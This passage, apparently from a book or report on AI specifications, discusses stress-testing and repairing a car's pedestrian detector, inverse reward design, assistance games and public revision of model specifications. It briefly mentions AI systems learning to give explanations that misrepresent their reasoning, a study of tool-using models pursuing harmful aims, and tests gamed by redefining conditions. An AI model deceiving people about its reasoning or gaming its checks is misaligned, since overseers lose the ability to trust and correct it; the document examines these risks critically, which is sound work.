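A detector that passes separate tests for children, wheelchair users and fog may still miss a child in fog, because none of the tests included one. Success on one test is also often a poor guide to success on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, all 100 copies were between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent accurate. Their accuracy varied much more on most of the stress tests, and a copy that did well on one stress test was usually only slightly more likely to do well on another.

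A detector can also pass for the wrong reason. If all the wheelchairs in the test have large rear wheels, a detector that responds to large wheels will pass but miss somebody in an electric wheelchair with small ones. Changing one feature at a time, as in an invariance test, can expose this, but only if a tester thinks of the wheels. The tests also don't cover capabilities missing from the list, which is a reason to search for failing scenarios as well. And if engineers train on the test pictures or keep whichever version does best on them, the capability test becomes another target that a detector can meet without meeting the need.

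Finally, D'Amour and colleagues advise applying a stress-test result only to the individual model tested, not to the method that produced it. So if the manufacturer retrains the detector on the same pictures with another seed, it should run the wheelchair test again, even if the new version scores the same on test set A.

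## Repairing and revising a specification

If a team finds that its car's pedestrian detector misses children in fog, the team can change the system, the requirement, or the list of conditions in which the car has to work. Any of these changes can remove the failure from the test report, but children are safer only if the car behaves differently as a result.

### From failures to obstacles

Bennaceur and colleagues organised their braking study around a repair procedure called REAL, in which a team looks for failures, explains them, repairs the cause and starts again.

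The search begins with a small grammar that lists the actors, surroundings and behaviours a scenario can contain, such as a child, fog and a crossing from left to right. A program generates a batch of scenarios from the grammar and runs them in a driving simulator. It gives high scores to scenarios where the car hits somebody, brakes late or brakes for no reason, then varies those scenarios to build the next batch. The search can't produce a scenario where a dog runs into the road unless somebody has added dogs to the grammar.

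The team then discards failures outside the conditions it intends the system for. A failure counts only if

> D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) is true

where θ stands for the settings of one scenario, D(θ) describes the road under those settings, and S and R are the specification and the requirement. Φ is the team's own check that the scenario is plausible and within the intended conditions. Whoever writes Φ has considerable power, because a failure that it excludes never leads to a repair.

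The remaining failures are grouped by *obstacle*, the KAOS term for a condition that stops a system from reaching a goal. Bennaceur and colleagues found three obstacles: pedestrians who look small in the picture, clothing or backgrounds that make a person hard to pick out, and fog. Naming the obstacle helps to locate the fault. For small pedestrians, the fault lies in the detector, while fog puts the assumption of good visibility in doubt. The team grouped the failures by hand and expects larger studies to need software for this, with people still judging the result.

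A repair can change any of the three parts of the relation between D, S and R.

| What changes | Aim | For the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| The system | D, S′ ⊨ R | Retrain the detector, or brake gently when it is unsure |
| The requirement | D, S ⊨ R′ | State how hard the car must brake at each level of confidence |
| The stated conditions | D″, S ⊨ R | Set a limit on how thick the fog may be |

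The team then searches again, because a repair in one place often causes a failure in another. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the process must eventually end.

### Five repairs to one braking system

They tried five repairs on the simulated car.

| Repair | Details | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger detector | A bigger version of the same model | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and time per picture from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. Late braking at short distances persisted. |
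| Many new examples | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in scenarios that had failed before fell from 100 to 0 per cent in normal weather. In 50 per cent fog, successful braking rose from 0 to 100 per cent. |
| A few new examples | Further training with 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5 per cent, and the failures with children and in fog remained. |
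| Cautious braking | Partial braking from 30 per cent confidence, full braking above 85 per cent | Collisions with children fell from 100 to 8 per cent (2 of 25 runs). The car stopped for every adult in the clothing tests. |
| Clearer requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, processing time and confidence | Not a measured change |

Mean average precision is a combined score that also depends on how closely the detector's boxes fit the people in the picture, so 0.55 does not mean that 55 per cent of the reports were right. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the longer processing time, but that is hard to accept because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The larger detector may instead have needed more pictures before its confidence was high enough.

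The 1,000 examples gave the best result, but Bennaceur and colleagues do not say how many runs produced it, and a few runs without failures would prove little. The new examples also came from the same simulator that ran the tests, while the original detector had learned from photographs. Part of the gain may come from the detector adapting to the simulator's graphics, which would not help a real child. The 50 examples failed, but two attempts with different kinds of pictures cannot show how many examples a team needs.

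With cautious braking, the car had collisions in 2 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 26 per cent (exact 95 per cent confidence interval). This is clearly better than hitting every child, but the repaired car could still hit one in four. Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how many needless stops it made, and a car that starts to brake at 30 per cent confidence will presumably make more of them.

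Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that the car needed coordinated repairs in several places, and they credit these repairs with the fall from 100 to 8 per cent. But cautious braking alone produced that fall, and in the scenarios they tested, retraining on the 1,000 examples worked better without it. Combining the two may still be useful because retraining helps mainly with the kinds of picture in the new data, while cautious braking may also help with undiscovered failures, as long as the detector gives at least a weak signal that something is there. The researchers also say that the results do not isolate the effect of REAL. An engineer who had never heard of it might have noticed that the detector missed children and added pictures of them.

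### The written reward as evidence

With REAL, somebody has to find the failure first. Other researchers build systems that treat their objective as incomplete from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking of places with dirt and grass, so her reward does not penalise lava. If the robot then goes somewhere with lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight into it.

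Inverse reward design avoids this in four steps.

1. The robot receives Alice's written reward, w̃, together with a map of the kind of place she had in mind.
2. It considers many candidates for the reward she really wants. For each candidate w, it calculates how likely she would have been to write w̃, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the places they are thinking of:

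> P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the value, by w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces on Alice's map)

3. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a probability for each candidate.
4. The robot picks the route that does best under the least favourable of the likely candidates.

In the formula, β measures how good a designer Alice is. Her map contains no lava, so no reward she could have written would have sent the robot across lava there. The reward she wrote is therefore equally likely whatever she thinks of lava, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it. It does learn about grass, which is on the map.

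An example with invented figures shows why the last step matters. Suppose the robot is left with three equally likely values for crossing the lava: −20, 0 and +20. The short route is worth 8 plus that value, and the detour is worth 5. The short route is worth 8 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would cross the lava. Its worst case is −12, so a robot that plans for the worst takes the detour.

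Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The method avoided lava reliably when the robot had a separate signal for each type of ground. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no signal for lava, provided the reward used those measurements directly. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier had to put lava into one of the three. In another test, two sensors had always agreed on Alice's map, but on the new map one classed lava as target and the other classed it as grass. The robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

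Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the method's practical limits. To compare the candidates, the robot has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is feasible on a small grid but not on a street. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of things the robot can measure, and that designers' mistakes are random, although people often make the same mistake more than once. Planning for the worst makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold. A car built this way might refuse to enter a street with a new kind of paving.

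Even a team that never runs the method can use one part of it, which is to record the conditions the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward. The written reward means little without that record. If the manufacturer keeps one, its engineers will know that a braking reward tuned on dry streets is no guide to braking on ice.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, nobody hands the system a finished reward. A person and a system act in the same surroundings and share a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, on both their actions and on the goal θ. Only the person knows θ. The system has to choose its actions so as to maximise

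> J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

the expected total reward, in which γ makes later rewards count for less. Since this total depends on the person's real goal and not on their approval, flattering or deceiving them gains the system nothing. Watching them, asking questions and accepting corrections can all pay, because each gives information about θ. What an action reveals depends on what the person would have done with a different goal, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. If somebody building a shape from blocks puts one at the side, this points to a wide shape only if they would have put it on top for a tall one.

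Researchers had mostly solved small assistance games, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. A standard training algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The paper's own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan and the player's next action, and uses these predictions to search through possible future actions.

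With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from 245 to 179 on average and built about a quarter of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the player broke one.

These results required a good model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and combined what they learned with a planning program. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real players' actions poorly. The test houses were also of the same general kind as the training houses, so the assistant was unsure which house the player wanted but never had to consider that the player might want something other than a house.

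### When the model of the person is wrong

Both methods can lead a robot to misinterpret what a person does. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. Inverse reward design would fail in the same way if the robot wrongly assumed that Alice had lava in mind, because it would treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless.

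In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the typical error of this kind did no harm, because the robot ended up with an equally good plan, but a few errors were very harmful. The worst results came when the robot and the person each considered options that the other did not, and only the robot had considered the best option. In the extreme case, the option the robot thought the person had chosen was the worst possible one for the person's true goal, so the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted.

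Mechergui and Sreedharan object that there may be no single true reward to infer, as in their example of a supervisor who confused two switches. They propose inferring which places the person expects the system to visit or avoid, and asking about those that block a plan. On their largest maps, of 81 to 144 squares, this took about 2 to 14 questions on average. They report that inverse reward design violated some expectations in almost every case, but they tested a modified version without the probabilities, which removed the caution that protects the robot from lava. Their own method never violates an expectation, provided the system already knows what the user believes about the surroundings and the user answers correctly, which are strong assumptions outside a grid.

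Another objection is that the uncertainty eventually becomes too small to justify asking. Suppose a car is learning how its owner likes it to brake, and its designers have allowed for two possibilities, early and gentle or late and firm. Asking her carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong guess a penalty of 10, so asking is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong is above 10 per cent. That chance starts at 50 per cent. Each time she brakes firmly herself, the odds that she prefers firm braking double. After three such observations the chance of being wrong is 1 in 9, so the car still asks, but after four it is 1 in 17 and the car stops asking.

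That is the right behaviour if one of the two possibilities is true. But the owner may brake firmly on her way to work and want gentle braking when her elderly father is in the car. The designers did not allow for this, so by Saturday the car is confident and brakes hard without asking. Another month of commuting would only increase its confidence. Designers can reserve some probability for "none of these", but then they must specify what the car should do in that case.

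### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper first released in December 2025, argues that no fixed statement of values can keep a highly capable, autonomous system reliably on course. This covers rewards, written principles and learned models of what people want. The argument combines three older philosophical problems:

- David Hume observed that facts alone do not establish what ought to be done. A person who prefers answer A to answer B may be acting on a conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case.
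- Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no single ranking can represent them all.
- A system's own use changes the world for which its designers wrote the values down. Suppose they ask for transparency, by which they mean clear explanations. The system then learns to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. "Transparency" now has two meanings, and the original statement does not distinguish them.

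Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that these undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices helps only if those choices reflect consistent values, which Berlin denies. Keeping several objectives separate is consistent with Berlin's point, but their meanings may change once the system is in use. Spizzirri attributes the trap to *closure*, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. Fixed specifications remain acceptable for narrow tools under outside supervision, presumably including the braking system.

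Spizzirri argues that continually updating a specification is the right direction but not enough, because each update only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. An "open" specification would instead let the system revise both its objective and the concepts behind it through continuous interaction with people. Spizzirri admits that the strongest objection to the paper is that open specification is a placeholder for a solution, and leaves the answer to five further papers.

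The point about changing surroundings is the most convincing of the three. If cars brake reliably, people may step out in front of them more readily, and a detector trained on old recordings could then misjudge who is about to cross. Engineers can notice this and change the labels, but they have to do so before the difference becomes dangerous. Spizzirri accepts that frequent updates can keep it tolerable. Hume's problem is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a parliament or an approval authority can ban hitting pedestrians without deriving the ban from data. Berlin's conflicts are real, but any system that acts has to settle them somehow, and Spizzirri concedes that this includes an open system.

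The evidence for the trap is thin. Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which leading models with access to tools pursued harmful aims far more often than ordinary tests had suggested. There was no open system for comparison, so the study cannot show that fixed specifications caused this behavior. The proposed cure also has a serious drawback. If a system can change its own definition of "safe", people lose the fixed standard they would need to tell that it had become less safe. Until somebody demonstrates an open system that works, it is sensible for people to keep control of the specification and revise it often, much as the parties to an incomplete contract renegotiate it.

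### How published specifications change

Developers of chat assistants revise their written specifications in public. OpenAI issues its Model Spec in dated versions, including several in 2025. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a new one in 2026. Dated versions let a reader compare the wording and see when a rule changed. A complete replacement lets the writers rethink the whole document, but makes it harder to trace a single rule. The company decides on the changes in either case, and it takes separate testing to show whether the model behaves differently.

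In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) compared Claude's constitution with their own criteria and found that it did not cover critical points well enough. They want every change to such documents to be public, and they want the documents divided into sections that people can revise separately. Each statement should have a source, and the document should state who wrote it and for whom. The people it affects should help write it. They propose this for national models, using Denmark as the example.

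Their most useful idea is to mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group and concerns values rather than facts. The document then includes the minority's wording beside the majority's, and the same body drafts both so that the minority's version is not worse written. Readers can then see if one group is in the minority at every revision. The manufacturer of the braking system could do the same if its reviewers disagree about how close to a person the car may stop, and the losing version would then be available as a candidate for the next revision.

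Beltoft and colleagues also simulated attacks on this process. A thousand citizens proposed provisions, and a committee of 50 voted on them. Half the committee's seats were reserved for developers, and the rest went to citizens drawn at random. The process withstood attacks by up to 55 per cent of citizens when they pushed harmful provisions, and by up to 80 per cent when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

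Those results follow largely from the assumption that every developer is honest. In the simulation, honest members vote for a harmful proposal 15 per cent of the time and malicious members 95 per cent of the time, and a proposal needs half the votes to pass. If every citizen is malicious, a harmful proposal gets on average 55 per cent of the votes when developers hold half the seats, and 35 per cent when they hold three quarters. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three quarters of the citizens were malicious, nearly everything the committee adopted was harmful. The process is meant to share out the developers' power, but it is safest when it relies on them most.

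A revision process also needs enough people to do the work. In the simulation, even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, because the committee could handle 20 items a round and the citizens made 20 proposals a round in addition to their claims of disagreement.

### Rules for revision

Before anything goes wrong, the manufacturer should decide what will trigger a review of the specification. Triggers should include a collision or near miss, a new camera, a new kind of road user, a score on the visible test that rises while the hidden score does not, and evidence that the test marks right answers wrong. The manufacturer should also hold a review on a fixed date each year, because slow changes, such as pedestrians growing bolder, may never produce an incident. A trigger should start a review without committing anybody to a change, so that an engineer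 who reports a near miss does not first have to prove that the specification is wrong.

People who gain from a change to a specification can propose it and supply evidence, but they should not decide on it. A supplier whose detector has just failed is often the first to notice that a test is unfair, and may well be right. When the safety team asks the approval authority to relax a target, someone should represent the pedestrians before the authority decides. The record should contain the old and new wording, the reason for the change and any dissent.

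After a change, the team has to repeat all the tests, not just the one that failed, because fixing one failure can cause another. It also needs new test cases from a different source than the material used for the repair. For example, if the team adds 1,000 simulated children to the training data, it should test the detector on footage of real children.

The old detector should take the new test too, and the new detector the old one. Suppose the manufacturer retrains its detector and at the same time removes thick fog from the test. With invented figures, the miss rates for children might be:

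| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| New detector | 2.9% | 0.7% |

The manufacturer could truthfully report a fall from 3.0 to 0.7 per cent, but 2.2 of those 2.3 percentage points come from changing the test.

A test can be made easier without lowering the standard. OpenAI's audits found coding problems that a faultless programmer would have failed, and removing them raises scores legitimately. Reviewers can therefore ask whether a perfect system would have failed the old version. If it would, the change corrects a mistake. If only the supplier's system failed, the change lowers the standard, and somebody has to justify that openly. Lowering it can be justified, for instance, if no available detector can meet the target but existing ones still perform much better than the drivers they would help. In that case the manufacturer should publish the new figure,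 state that it is lower, and set a date for reviewing it.

Changes to the stated conditions need the closest attention, because a team can satisfy almost any requirement by excluding the cases where its system fails. If the detector misses children in thick fog, the manufacturer might limit the system to visibility above 50 metres. The change is justified if the car measures visibility and, when it falls below the limit, slows down and warns the driver. If the car drives on as before, the change improves the test result but leaves children in the same danger. The limit could be worded the same way in both cases, so reviewers have to check what the car does in the fog.
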